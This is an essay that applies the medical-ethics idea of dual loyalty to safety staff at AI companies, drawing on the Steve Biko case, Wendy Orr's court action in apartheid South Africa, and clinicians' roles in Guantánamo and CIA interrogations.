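# Dual loyalty conflicts for safety staff embedded inside AI companies

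## What dual loyalty means and how it applies to safety staff in AI companies

Dual loyalty is a term from medical ethics for a professional's simultaneous obligations to the people the profession serves and to a third party, usually the employer. An army doctor, for example, must care for a wounded soldier but also obey a commander who wants that soldier back at the front. A factory doctor examines the workers but is paid by the factory. Most of the time the two obligations call for the same thing, but they conflict when an honest diagnosis or the right treatment would go against the employer's interests.

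Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ safety staff to research, test, assess or limit the dangers of the company's own models. Many of these employees believe they also owe a wider duty to the public, who will be affected by the models. Doctors have faced this kind of conflict for far longer, and inquiries, court files, surveys and experiments show how they behaved. How much an AI company can learn from them depends on how similar the two positions are.

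### The 2002 definition

*Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice*, published in 2002, gives a widely cited definition of dual loyalty. It is a "role conflict" in which a clinician owes professional duties to a patient but also has obligations to someone else, such as an employer, an insurer or the state. Those obligations can be "express or implied, real or perceived". The definition comes from the International Dual Loyalty Working Group, a body of health professionals, ethicists and lawyers. Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation, and the University of Cape Town convened the group in Durban in 2000. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had found that doctors and nurses took part in abuses under apartheid or kept silent about them, and had called for standards.

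"Role conflict" means that the problem comes from the job, so a conscientious doctor in a badly designed post faces it as much as a careless one. The duties to the patient come from the profession. In the Declaration of Geneva, the modern successor to the Hippocratic Oath, doctors pledge to put the patient's health first. The group allowed that the patient may also be a community whose health a clinician looks after. An express obligation to the third party is easy to recognise because it appears in a contract, an order or a statute.

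Implied and perceived obligations count because they change what people do without leaving a record. The working group traced the pressure on doctors to laws and threats, but also to an institution's culture and the doctor's own sense of duty to the state. Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001), an essay from the group's early days, describes a hospital in South Carolina whose staff agreed with local police to run cocaine tests on every woman who came for prenatal care or to give birth. At first the staff referred only women who refused treatment for prosecution. Later they offered many women no treatment, and police arrested some of them in the hospital. The staff did this of their own accord, so a definition limited to express obligations would not cover their case. The US Supreme Court held the tests unconstitutional, yet no doctor or nurse faced a disciplinary charge, and the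 staff seemed unaware that they had betrayed their patients' trust.

A tester at an AI company can be in the same position even when no manager has asked her to soften a result. She knows the release date, likes her colleagues, and believes the world is safer if her company leads the field rather than a less careful rival.

Having two loyalties is not misconduct. A doctor assessing a disability benefit claim may have to write something that costs the claimant money, and a doctor who finds a dangerous infection may have to report it. Societies accept these departures from the patient's interest because they serve a purpose most people endorse. The working group considered a departure acceptable if the professional or institution weighed the interests fairly, openly, and in a way consistent with human rights.

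### How it differs from a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a personal stake, such as pay or shares, that may bias judgment. For example, a doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic might send patients there for scans they do not need. The working group set such cases apart from dual loyalty because no outside authority has a claim on the doctor. A prison doctor who gives antipsychotic drugs to a prisoner with no mental illness, because the prison wants order, may gain nothing personally, but he is putting his loyalty to the prison ahead of his loyalty to his patient.

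In AI companies, conflicts of interest and dual loyalty tend to occur together. A tester whose shares will rise after a successful launch has a conflict of interest. She also has dual loyalty, because her employer expects one thing of her and the public may need another. Selling the shares would remove the conflict of interest but not the dual loyalty. The distinction matters when a company writes rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic or family or romantic ties to anyone there. A risk report is a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. Anthropic employees draft these reports, and no rule about shareholdings could make them independent of their employer.

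### What the working group proposed

Medical codes already demanded complete loyalty to the patient, and the working group thought that demand was part of the problem. Everyone knew there were legitimate exceptions, but the codes mostly left them out, so a doctor under pressure could not tell a legitimate request from an abusive one. The group proposed a narrower rule with no exceptions. When the patient's human rights conflict with the interests of the state, the professional must put the patient first and actively resist demands to do otherwise.

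The group turned to human rights because the usual framework in bioethics has four principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice) with no fixed order among them, so people can reason carefully from them and reach very different conclusions. The group gave an example from Cape Town, where in 1997 the provincial health department asked a teaching hospital to refuse treatment to illegal immigrants and report them. The hospital's ethics committee concluded that clinicians should not do this gatekeeping, and the hospital gave the job to clerks, which spared the doctors but did not help the patients. A human rights analysis would have started with whether the policy discriminated against the patients, regardless of who enforced it.

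The group wrote fourteen general guidelines around this rule, and further sets for prisons, refugee care, workplaces, forensic evaluation and the military. The seventh general guideline matters most for the comparison with AI. Under it, a professional may depart from loyalty to the patient only within a framework of exceptions set by a competent standard-setting body, and should tell the patient. She should not balance society's interest against the patient's rights on her own. "Competent" means knowledgeable about medical ethics and free of undue state influence, so a medical association controlled by a repressive government does not qualify. Under the sixth guideline, going along with a violation, even silently, is itself a breach of loyalty. Under one of the workplace guidelines, health professionals should not help a factory create a false impression of safety by cleaning up before an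 inspection, and should alert the inspectors.

The group did not expect individuals to manage this alone. It called the combination of vulnerable professionals and absent oversight "lethal", and asked employers and governments to rearrange the jobs:

- Prison doctors should not report to prison administrators. Where a separate line is impossible, as in an army, they should report to other health professionals and not to the officers who run operations.
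- Salaries should come from a source other than the department that uses the service.
- Contracts should put the duty to report abuses above any secrecy clause.
- Staff should rotate out of closed institutions before they come to identify with them.
- An independent ombudsman should take complaints and give advice, and the law should protect those who speak up.

These were proposals. The case for them rests on documented abuses and on the members' experience, not on measured results.

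More than twenty years later the evidence has the same gap. Suh, Robinson and Kaplan (2025), in *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed work in English published up to February 2024. The settings were jails and prisons, military combat zones and detention, immigration detention, and involuntary psychiatric care. Two reviewers screened each paper independently and a third helped to settle disagreements. Of 639 studies they kept 63, a mixture of empirical studies, case reports and ethical argument, and coded each for the competing loyalty, the setting, the kind of conflict and the proposed remedy. They sorted whatever competes with the patient into five categories:

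- institutions and organisations, such as prison administrations, armies, insurers and corporations;
- laws and regulations, including reporting duties and the fear of liability;
- ethical, moral and professional commitments, such as religious belief or the wish to save scarce resources for other patients;
- social and public responsibilities, such as public safety and national security;
- individual people, among them colleagues, supervisors, relatives and the professional herself.

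A review of this kind can show what sorts of conflict occur but not how often. The reviewers also inferred some of the conflicts from papers that did not use the term "dual loyalty". They counted a clinician's personal interests among the loyalties, and so included conflicts of interest, which the 2002 group had deliberately excluded. Their table of remedies repeats much of the older list (separate employers, whistleblower protection, independent review), and Suh and colleagues end by calling for work to develop and evaluate such measures.

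Public safety, one of the five categories, has a different role when the professional works on AI. In a prison, it competes with the patient's interests. AI safety staff owe their wider duty to the public, so an employer who disagrees with them can also appeal to the public's interests, for example by arguing that if the company holds a model back, a worse company will release one like it. While a prison governor can seldom claim to be acting for the prisoner, an AI executive can claim, sometimes sincerely and sometimes correctly, to be acting for the same people as the tester.

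### What safety staff do, and who can overrule them

Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, and look for cases where models do not. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities. One test under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is whether a model gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. If it does, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release. Others write the risk reports, and senior staff advise on whether to release the model. Job titles vary, and one person may do several of these things.

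At OpenAI the advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. In 2025 the advisory group's chair was an employee serving a one-year term, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*; a spokesperson said the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. The rotation the working group wanted would instead take people out of the institution.

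Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power to appoint directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals would impose much of the risk anyway. Outside review is compulsory only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, though the trust can ask for a review at any time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar.

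At both companies, safety staff advise and executives decide, and those executives are also responsible for products and revenue. By the working group's standard, the safety staff are in the position of a prison doctor who reports to the governor. However, at least 200 Anthropic employees see each risk report without redactions, which makes it harder to suppress a finding, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of an employer) to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI stated a broader commitment in the first version of its framework, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If a company means this, an employee who puts the public first is in conflict with it only when the two disagree about what the public needs.

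### A worrying result a week before release

Suppose a tester is checking whether a new model can help an amateur make a known pathogen. Earlier models always failed at one laboratory step, but this one gets past it in four runs out of twenty. The improvement may be real, or it may come from how she phrased the questions. Repeating the test properly with outside biologists would take three weeks. The release is in seven days, and she has roughly six choices about what to do.

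- She can treat the result as noise and sign off. This costs her nothing now. If the result was real, strangers bear the cost, and she will know what she left out.
- She can report exactly what she saw, with her doubts, and leave the decision to others. The working group asked much the same of forensic doctors: state the finding, say where the evidence runs out, give the other explanations. The price is control. Leadership may read "uncertain" as "safe".
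- She can ask for a delay. That costs the company money and perhaps its lead, and it costs her some credit. If the repeat finds nothing, her next warning will carry less weight.
- She can go over her manager's head. At Anthropic she could file an anonymous report, choose among several recipients and count on a promise of protection from retaliation. But the channel exists for breaches of the company's policy. If the executives follow every step and simply judge the risk acceptable, they have breached nothing.
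- She can tell a regulator, a journalist or the public. She may lose her job and face a claim for breach of confidence, with whatever protection whistleblower law gives her, and she may publish a hint that helps the wrong reader.
- She can refuse to put her name to the assessment, or resign. She gives up income and influence, and the company loses the person who noticed.

The second choice is probably the professional one most of the time. Whether it is enough depends on whether the duty ends once the right person has the finding, a question doctors have faced too. The working group held that a doctor whose report changes nothing should report further, to civil or medical authorities able to stop the abuse, and ask colleagues and professional bodies for support. The tester would have trouble following that advice because of how her work differs from medicine.

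### Three differences from medicine

One objection to applying dual loyalty to a safety employee at an AI company is that she has no identifiable patient. A prison doctor knows whom he is treating, but she cannot identify the people a model might harm, and most of them will never hear of her. The working group left public health roles out of its project because they involve no clinical relationship, and it acknowledged that ethical analysis of those roles was less developed. The best reply is that the group did include clinicians responsible for whole communities and found that they also face dual loyalty conflicts. An employer can pressure a professional however many people are at risk.

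A safety researcher also has no licence to lose, and no disciplinary body can bar her from practice. The seventh guideline depends on a recognised authority to decide which exceptions are legitimate, and her field has none. Codes of ethics for computing professionals exist, but she can do her job without signing one. Doctors do have licences, but in 2002 the working group observed that licensing bodies in most countries did not treat violations of patients' human rights as grounds for discipline, so many of the doctors in the documented medical cases had little reason to fear losing theirs.

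The field also has no settled standard of what counts as harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems without giving a number, and concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its own danger thresholds required judgments "more subjective than we would like", and it issued five versions of its policy between that month and July. Standards can also change in response to competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". Fortune also reported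 that experts were split over the changes. Even so, much of what goes wrong in medicine can be identified without a theory of harm, because it consists of leaving out or altering a finding, and a finding such as four runs out of twenty is the same however harm is defined.

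## Police doctors in apartheid South Africa: the death of Steve Biko and Wendy Orr's court case

One of the best-documented cases of doctors leaving out findings involved the district surgeon's office in Port Elizabeth, South Africa (now Gqeberha). In September 1977 two doctors there, Ivor Lang and Benjamin Tucker, examined Steve Biko, the 30-year-old founder of the Black Consciousness Movement, while the security police held him. They recorded little of what they saw, and he died of head injuries. Eight years later Wendy Orr, a young doctor who worked under Lang and Tucker in the same office, wrote down her patients' injuries and took the police to court.

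### The district surgeon's job

District surgeons were doctors whom the national health department employed to treat prisoners and detainees and to do forensic work for the police. The law required them to provide medical care, record inmates' health and check food and sanitation. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated apartheid-era abuses, and its *TRC Final Report* describes great pressure on district surgeons to support the police and prisons in the name of national security. They had dual loyalty even though the police did not pay their salaries. The job also had low status, and other doctors saw it as work for people who could not make a living in private practice.

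A district surgeon and a magistrate had to see each detainee at least every two weeks. *Torture and death in Port Elizabeth, 1985* (Orr, 2025) describes a report that a doctor completed on one such visit to Biko in August 1977. In the space for complaints, someone had neatly typed Biko's request for water, soap and a comb, and his question "Is it compulsory for me to be naked". Neither the doctor nor the magistrate acted on these complaints.

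### 7 to 12 September 1977

Most of what is known about the next few days comes from the inquest that November, where Sydney Kentridge, the barrister for Biko's family, cross-examined the doctors. *The Doctors* (Bernstein, 1978) prints long extracts from the cross-examination. Hilda Bernstein opposed apartheid and added her own commentary, but the damaging admissions come from the doctors' testimony.

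Lang first saw Biko on the morning of 7 September, in the security police offices. Colonel Goosen of the security police had called him, saying that Biko would not speak. Lang found a cut lip, a bruise near the second rib, and swollen hands, feet and ankles. Biko's speech was slurred and he staggered when he walked. Goosen then asked for a certificate, and Lang wrote that he had found "no evidence of any abnormality or pathology". At the inquest Lang agreed that the certificate was highly incorrect, and said that a head injury had been "uppermost in my mind" from the moment he saw the lip. He had not asked Biko how he got hurt, even though Goosen was out of the room for about half the examination. Goosen had told him that Biko attacked an officer with a chair and had to be restrained. Goosen had also mentioned that Biko once studied medicine, which Lang agreed was probably a hint that Biko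 was faking.

The next day Goosen called again, and Lang brought Tucker, the chief district surgeon. Biko lay on a mat, chained by one foot, under blankets wet with urine. He said his head and back hurt. Tucker stroked the sole of his right foot and thought the big toe might have turned upwards, which in an adult suggests damage to the brain or spinal cord. The doctors left him under the wet blankets but asked for a specialist. Goosen agreed to have him moved to the hospital at Sydenham prison, where a consultant physician, Colin Hersch, examined him that night. Hersch found that the left big toe clearly turned upwards, and testified that he told Goosen something was wrong with Biko's nervous system.

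On 9 September Hersch drew fluid from Biko's spine and found blood in it. The needle could have caused the bleeding, but it had gone in easily, which made a brain injury more likely. Hersch wanted a neurosurgeon's opinion, and on 10 September the neurosurgeon R. Keeley discussed the case by telephone. According to Lang, Keeley saw no evidence of brain damage and thought observation was enough, but according to Hersch, Keeley accepted that there was brain damage. Lang then wrote in the hospital notes that he and Hersch had found no pathology and that the spinal test was normal. Both statements were untrue. Lang said he had left out a word and meant "gross pathology". Kentridge suggested that Lang had written this to get Biko back to the police quickly, which Lang denied.

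The police took Biko back on 11 September, and that afternoon he collapsed. Goosen could not reach Lang, so he called Tucker, who found Biko on the floor, breathing too fast, with froth at his mouth and a weak left arm. Tucker examined him for about five minutes and did not repeat the foot test. He recommended a hospital with trained staff. Goosen preferred a prison hospital, but the only nurse at Sydenham was away on a course, so Pretoria, about 1,200 kilometres away, was chosen. Tucker did not argue. He telephoned Lang, who advised sending Biko by plane or road. Tucker believed the police would use a minibus with mattresses, and told the inquest he had thought of it as a "quasi-ambulance".

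The police drove Biko to Pretoria in a Land Rover, with no nurse and no medical records. There, another district surgeon gave him a vitamin injection and ordered a drip. Biko died on the floor of a cell on 12 September.

Kentridge asked why Tucker had not stood up for his patient. Tucker replied that he had not known one could "override the decisions made by a responsible police officer". Bernstein attributes nearly the same answer to Lang. Tucker and Lang both agreed that they had put the patient's interests below those of security. Professor Gordon, an assessor at the inquest, asked Tucker why he had not threatened to withdraw from the case unless Biko went to hospital. Tucker does not seem to have thought of such an open refusal, like the one a US Navy nurse later made at Guantánamo. He said that he had not expected Biko's condition to become serious and that Biko might still have been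 shamming, though he conceded that nobody could fake blood in the spinal fluid.

The doctors had a partial excuse. All three testified that Goosen never mentioned a blow to the head, and Lang said that a false history could have misled him. The police did lie. When five officers applied to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission for amnesty in the 1990s, they said that Biko had hit his head on a wall during a scuffle, and they later admitted agreeing on false affidavits for the original investigation. The scuffle account is also doubtful. At a reopened inquest in 2026, the forensic pathologist Shakeera Holland testified that the injuries dated from different times over several days (Blaauw, 2026, *Biko's injuries point to repeated, brutal assaults over days, inquest hears*). A High Court judge halted that inquest indefinitely on 9 September at the request of Biko's family, who wanted time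 to translate thousands of pages from Afrikaans and to prepare evidence from Biko's widow (Daily Maverick, 2026).

The excuse fails because the doctors suspected a head injury anyway. When Kentridge asked Lang to imagine a holidaymaker's child with the same signs, Lang said he would have insisted on hospital immediately. Hersch said a private patient would have been in hospital. They knew what care the signs required but applied a different standard to a prisoner of the security police.

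Better doctors might not have saved Biko. Another expert, Professor Simpson, put the point of no return six to eight hours after the head injury. If the injury happened early on 7 September, as the police originally maintained, Lang's first visit may have been in time. But Jacobus Benecke, one of the surviving officers, testified in 2026 that the struggle took place on 6 September, in which case every doctor arrived too late.

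Years later, Tucker wrote that he had become "too closely identified with the interest of the organs of the State", above all the police, with whom he dealt almost daily. He was apologising in public and wanted his licence back, so he had reason to choose his words carefully. But the inquest evidence fits his account, since he, Lang and Hersch first prepared their testimony with the barrister for the police.

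### Eight years to a disciplinary hearing

The inquest magistrate sent his findings to the South African Medical and Dental Council, which licensed doctors, because he saw enough evidence of misconduct or negligence to require an answer. The council took two and a half years to respond. In 1980 its preliminary inquiry found that the doctors had no case to answer, and the full council agreed. The Medical Association of South Africa, the profession's voluntary body, supported the decision and implied that doctors who objected had political motives. Fifty doctors at Edendale Hospital signed a letter of protest that September. Other doctors petitioned the council for a new inquiry in February 1982, but it refused because, according to South African History Online, there was no new evidence.

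Six doctors then sued the council: Frances Ames, Joe Veriava, Trefor Jenkins, Dumisani Mzamane, Tim Wilson and Phillip Tobias. On 30 January 1985 the Pretoria Supreme Court ruled for them. It found prima facie evidence of misconduct, set aside the council's decision, ordered a full disciplinary inquiry and made the council pay the costs. The inquest evidence had been available since 1977, but it took a lawsuit to force the council to hear it.

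The council found Tucker guilty of disgraceful conduct and Lang of the lesser charge of improper conduct. According to Time's *Disgraceful Conduct*, the grounds against Tucker included examining Biko inadequately and letting the police drive him to Pretoria. Accounts of the penalties conflict. According to the commission's report, the council struck Tucker off the register and gave Lang a three-month suspension that never took effect. The Mail & Guardian, reporting Professor Peter Folb's evidence to the commission, wrote that Tucker was suspended for three months. In other accounts, Lang received only a caution. Either way, Lang never had to stop practising, and the council later restored Tucker's licence. The health department had meanwhile promoted Lang to replace Tucker as chief district surgeon.

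The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on the health sector in 1997, which Orr, by then a commissioner, helped to organise. It found that the council had failed in its statutory duty by neglecting to investigate Lang and Tucker until a court made it. It also found failings by the medical association and its committees. The council's successor had defended the old body's independence, pointing out that health professionals paid for all of its work and that the minister appointed only a minority of its members. Despite these formal safeguards, the council protected the two state doctors. The commission noted that many people had seen the council as practically an arm of the state.

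### Wendy Orr's court case

Orr joined the Port Elizabeth office in 1985, in her first year after her internship. The government had paid for part of her medical training and she owed it work in return. She hated the job. In July the government declared a state of emergency, which let police detain anyone they considered a threat to the state for 14 days or more without trial. They detained more people than police cells could hold, so hundreds went to two ordinary prisons, where Orr held the daily clinics.

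Some of the men she saw there had been beaten at a police station before they arrived. Mbulelo Sogoni came to her in a wheelchair, unable to speak, with more weals on his back than she could count. Others arrived healthy and were injured later. Ernest Malgas had no complaints when he entered St Alban's prison on 9 August. Six days later Orr found bruising deep in the muscles of his back and buttocks, and a nurse told her that the police had taken him away for interrogation the day before. Prison records and staff could therefore help to show when he was injured and who had custody of him at the time. In an account carried by the South African broadcaster SABC, Orr said that 60 to 70 percent of emergency detainees complained of some injury.

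Orr told her superiors, who already knew because they held clinics in the same prisons. In *Uncompromised Professional Responsibility in Apartheid South Africa*, Orr (2015) recalls that they told her to record the injuries and prescribe treatment. That was more than Lang had done for Biko, but it left the police free to keep assaulting detainees. By late August she felt she could not go on working this way.

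She then came into contact with Halton Cheadle, a human rights lawyer from Johannesburg, who offered to assemble a legal team, find the money and ask a court for an urgent order, provided she made her evidence public. She wrote a 41-page affidavit. In about ten days they collected 43 more affidavits from relatives of detainees and from people the police had released. They filed the papers on 24 September 1985. The police, taken by surprise, did not oppose the application, and Justice Eksteen granted the order the next day.

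The order barred police from assaulting or threatening emergency detainees in Port Elizabeth and nearby Uitenhage. It covered current and future detainees, and prison commanders had to read it aloud to them. The court extended it in November, and the applicants filed 93 further affidavits in December. According to Orr, the order restrained the police for a while. It had little effect outside the area, did not protect people held under other laws, and lapsed when the emergency ended in early 1986. Nobody seems to have counted assaults before and after the order, so her judgement is the best evidence of its effect.

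Orr received bouquets and death threats. The British Medical Association supported her, but the South African association did not contact her. She does not say in either essay what the health department did about her job, so the harm to her career is hard to judge. Thirty years later she was, to her knowledge, still the only district surgeon who had publicly exposed police torture of political detainees.

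### Why the outcomes differed

Lang worked in the office in both years, so his conduct in 1985 helps to separate the possible explanations. If Orr acted because attitudes had changed since 1977, or because the evidence had become too strong to ignore, Lang should have acted too. He had access to the same prisons and patients, and he had a personal warning in January, when the Pretoria court ruled that he had a case to answer over Biko. Yet in Orr's account, no superior did more than tell her to keep records and treat the injured.

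Timing and evidence help explain why Orr won. A judge could act on dozens of matching affidavits, but could not have acted the same way on one doctor's suspicion about one man. The emergency also brought Orr's patients to a prison clinic, away from their interrogators, whereas Goosen stood in the room for part of Lang's first examination. Orr had weeks to think, while Lang and Tucker had days. But none of this excuses Lang's certificate, because he did not need a pattern of cases to record a cut lip and a staggering walk.

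Orr said she objected because her conscience would not let her stand by, but the role of her character is hard to separate from how new she was. She had been in the post for only months and wanted to leave, while Tucker said he had worked with the police for so long that he took their side. Orr thinks the older doctors saw Biko as less than human. If so, their failure came partly from racism, and a different reporting line would not have eliminated it. The evidence comes from one office, so it cannot show how much character, time in the post and racism each mattered.

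Orr had recorded the injuries and complained to her superiors before she met the lawyer, Cheadle, so she was already motivated to act. He provided money, other witnesses and access to a judge whom neither the police nor the health department controlled. Without him, her notes would probably have stayed in the prison files with those of her colleagues. She calls their meeting a lucky accident, so other district surgeons may have been just as troubled but never found a way to act. The six doctors who sued the medical council also won in court after the profession's own procedures had failed.

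Orr and Veriava both later joined the Physicians for Human Rights working group on dual loyalty, and Orr chaired its subgroup on prisons. The health department, not the police, paid Port Elizabeth's district surgeons, which was one of the safeguards the group later recommended, but Tucker still deferred to a police colonel.

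## Doctors and psychologists at Guantánamo: interrogation and force-feeding

In January 2002 the United States opened a prison for terrorism suspects at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Doctors, nurses and medics treated the detainees, and a much smaller group, mostly psychologists, advised the interrogators. Like the Port Elizabeth doctors, both groups answered to a state institution and to a profession.

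Lang and Tucker broke rules that everyone agreed applied to them, but at Guantánamo the Pentagon held that some medical rules did not cover the advisers' work. An investigation for the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, later concluded that military officials had also helped shape psychologists' professional rules. A psychologist could therefore assist an interrogation without breaking her profession's code.

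### Advising the interrogators

The first clinicians to advise interrogators at Guantánamo were an army psychiatrist and an army psychologist who had expected to care for American soldiers under stress. According to a 2008 Senate Armed Services Committee report on the treatment of detainees, they arrived in mid-2002 and the command assigned them to the interrogation unit, though neither had trained for it. That autumn their superiors wanted harsher methods, and the two officers drew up a list that included stress positions, isolation and twenty-hour interrogations. In the same memo they warned that such methods tend to produce false information and can do harm that appears only months later. The command asked the Pentagon for permission to use many of the listed techniques, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved most of them in December. He withdrew his approval six weeks later,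 after the navy's senior lawyer objected.

The two officers gave their superiors the list they wanted and attached their doubts to it. This is a natural compromise for a worried employee, but it left the superiors free to use the list and ignore the doubts.

Their successors formed a standing unit. The unit's operating procedures, Joint Task Force Guantanamo's *Behavioral Science Consultation Team*, gave it the mission of supporting "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" detention and interrogation. Its members assessed individual detainees and their surroundings, advised interrogators, monitored the camp's mood and trained guards. They worked for the interrogation group, and a procedure for hospital staff, Joint Task Force Guantanamo's *Detention Medical Interface with Behavioral Science Consultation Team* (2005), specified that the team was "NOT" part of the medical group.

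### The Pentagon's 2006 instruction

International codes of medical ethics made such a team hard to justify. In 1975 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Tokyo, which forbids doctors to take part in torture or other cruel treatment, to be present when it happens, or to supply knowledge that assists it. The principles of medical ethics that the United Nations adopted in 1982 go further. They allow a health professional to have a professional relationship with a prisoner only to evaluate, protect or improve the prisoner's health, so a psychiatrist who helps an interrogator breaches them even if the interrogator does not mistreat the prisoner.

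The Pentagon replied that a doctor who advised interrogators was not acting as a doctor. Two law professors, Gregg Bloche and Jonathan Marks, reported this argument from David Tornberg, a senior Pentagon health official, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2005. Tornberg held that a medical degree certified a skill and was not a sacred vow, so a doctor who used that skill for interrogation did not owe the detainee what she would owe a patient.

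In June 2006 the Pentagon wrote this distinction into a binding instruction on medical support for detention. Staff who had a "professional provider-patient treatment relationship" with detainees could not supervise, conduct or direct interrogations, according to a letter defending the instruction (Department of Defense, 2006). Under separate standards, behavioral science consultants could assess a detainee's character and behaviour to advise interrogators, but could treat him only in an emergency. William Winkenwerder, the Pentagon's health chief, said that the consultants could not supervise, conduct or direct interrogations either, and that all health staff had to report abuse (*DoD Instruction Consolidates Detainee Medical Care Policy*, from DVIDS, the military's news service).

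There are good reasons to separate the two roles. A detainee who knows that his doctor talks to his interrogator will not tell the doctor much, and civilian forensic psychiatrists also assess people they do not treat. But forensic assessments come with protections. In its guidance on dual obligations, Physicians for Human Rights expects forensic doctors to explain their role, obtain specific consent and record a refusal. A defendant usually has a lawyer and a court date as well. The detainees had few of these protections, so separating the roles removed the consultant's duty to a patient and gave the detainee little in its place.

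In 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to participate directly in interrogations, and the World Medical Association amended the Declaration of Tokyo to forbid doctors from using medical knowledge to aid any interrogation, legal or illegal. Pentagon officials responded that they would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists. The stricter codes kept psychiatrists out of the interrogations, which continued with advice from psychologists, whose profession allowed it.

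### The CIA's medical office

In the CIA's secret prisons, staff from the agency's Office of Medical Services examined and treated detainees and also monitored their interrogations, including waterboarding, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report. Medical staff treated at least one detainee for swelling so that interrogators could keep depriving him of sleep by making him stand. CIA headquarters ordered that interrogating Abu Zubaydah, the agency's first important captive, take precedence over his medical care, and a bullet wound deteriorated. At least five detainees underwent rectal rehydration or feeding with no documented medical need.

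Some of the medical staff objected. One officer described the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, as a series of near drownings. Others pointed out that James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the contract psychologists who had devised the methods, were also judging the mental state of the men they interrogated. Like Orr, these doctors left a record by putting their objections in writing, but the objections went to the agency that ran the interrogations.

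In 2005 the Justice Department concluded that the CIA's interrogation techniques were not torture, partly because medical staff would be watching and could stop a session. Doctors who stayed to limit the harm therefore also helped make the legal case for continuing the interrogations.

### How the psychologists' association wrote its rules

A professional code could affect even secret work. In 2003 some people inside the CIA protested that Mitchell's role was unethical. Mel Gravitz, a psychologist and longtime CIA contractor, wrote an opinion that the APA's code should be read "flexibly", giving weight to an obligation to protect the nation. Mitchell continued in his role. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) describes the episode. The APA had hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin,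 to investigate claims that it had colluded with the government. His team of six lawyers worked for nearly eight months, reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people.

One of the rules they examined was Standard 1.02, on conflicts between ethics and law. The 1992 version required a psychologist in such a conflict to state her commitment to the code and try to resolve the matter. In 2002 the association added that if this failed, she could follow the law or her orders without violating the code. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi officials who said they had only followed orders. By contrast, Physicians for Human Rights describes wide agreement in medicine, across international and national declarations, that the law cannot oblige health professionals to act against medical ethics.

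Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes to the APA's rule predated the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the timing looks suspicious. Therapists in private practice, prison psychologists and military psychologists all had reasons to want the changes. For example, a court might order a therapist to hand over a patient's notes. During the revision, someone raised the Nuremberg problem with APA officials, who did not follow it up. The rule, written largely for ordinary conflicts, was already in place when psychologists began advising interrogators.

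The 2005 task force is harder to excuse. On 30 November 2004 the New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". The APA responded by creating the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security. APA members nominated 111 prominent psychologists, about 70 percent of whom had no military or government role, but the selection committee filled six of the ten seats with people from the military or the Pentagon. One of the other four members was a non-voting chair, so military and Pentagon members had a majority of six to three.

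Two army psychologists, Morgan Banks and Debra Dunivin, had particular influence. Banks was the senior psychologist at the Army Special Operations Command, and Dunivin led the psychologists who supported interrogations at Guantánamo. The day before the committee met, Dunivin sent the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, a letter naming five of the six military and Pentagon members the committee initially chose. Her husband, Russ Newman, ran the APA's most powerful department and sat in on the task force as an observer, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

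The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005. Banks wanted the report to follow the formula that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective", which he and Dunivin had already put into a draft Pentagon policy. Michael Wessells, a civilian expert on protecting children in war, wanted the report to define abuse by international law and specify which techniques were off limits. Jean Maria Arrigo and Nina Thomas, the other two civilians with a vote, supported using international law. The military members replied that they could not accept limits beyond American law. At that time the government defined torture very narrowly.

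Behnke's draft barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, except for a clear and legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. That exception would have covered most interrogations of terrorism suspects, but several military members still objected. Banks then handwrote a replacement that contained no prohibition, only a statement that psychologists who advised on interrogation should be "mindful" that the person might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

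Behnke promised Wessells and the other civilians that a casebook with concrete examples would follow in four to six months, and all three accepted the report. According to the investigators, the promise of more specific guidelines was crucial to Wessells's and Arrigo's agreement. Arrigo and Thomas also described intense pressure from the larger group. The APA's board used emergency powers to adopt the report as policy within a week. No casebook had appeared when Wessells resigned six months later.

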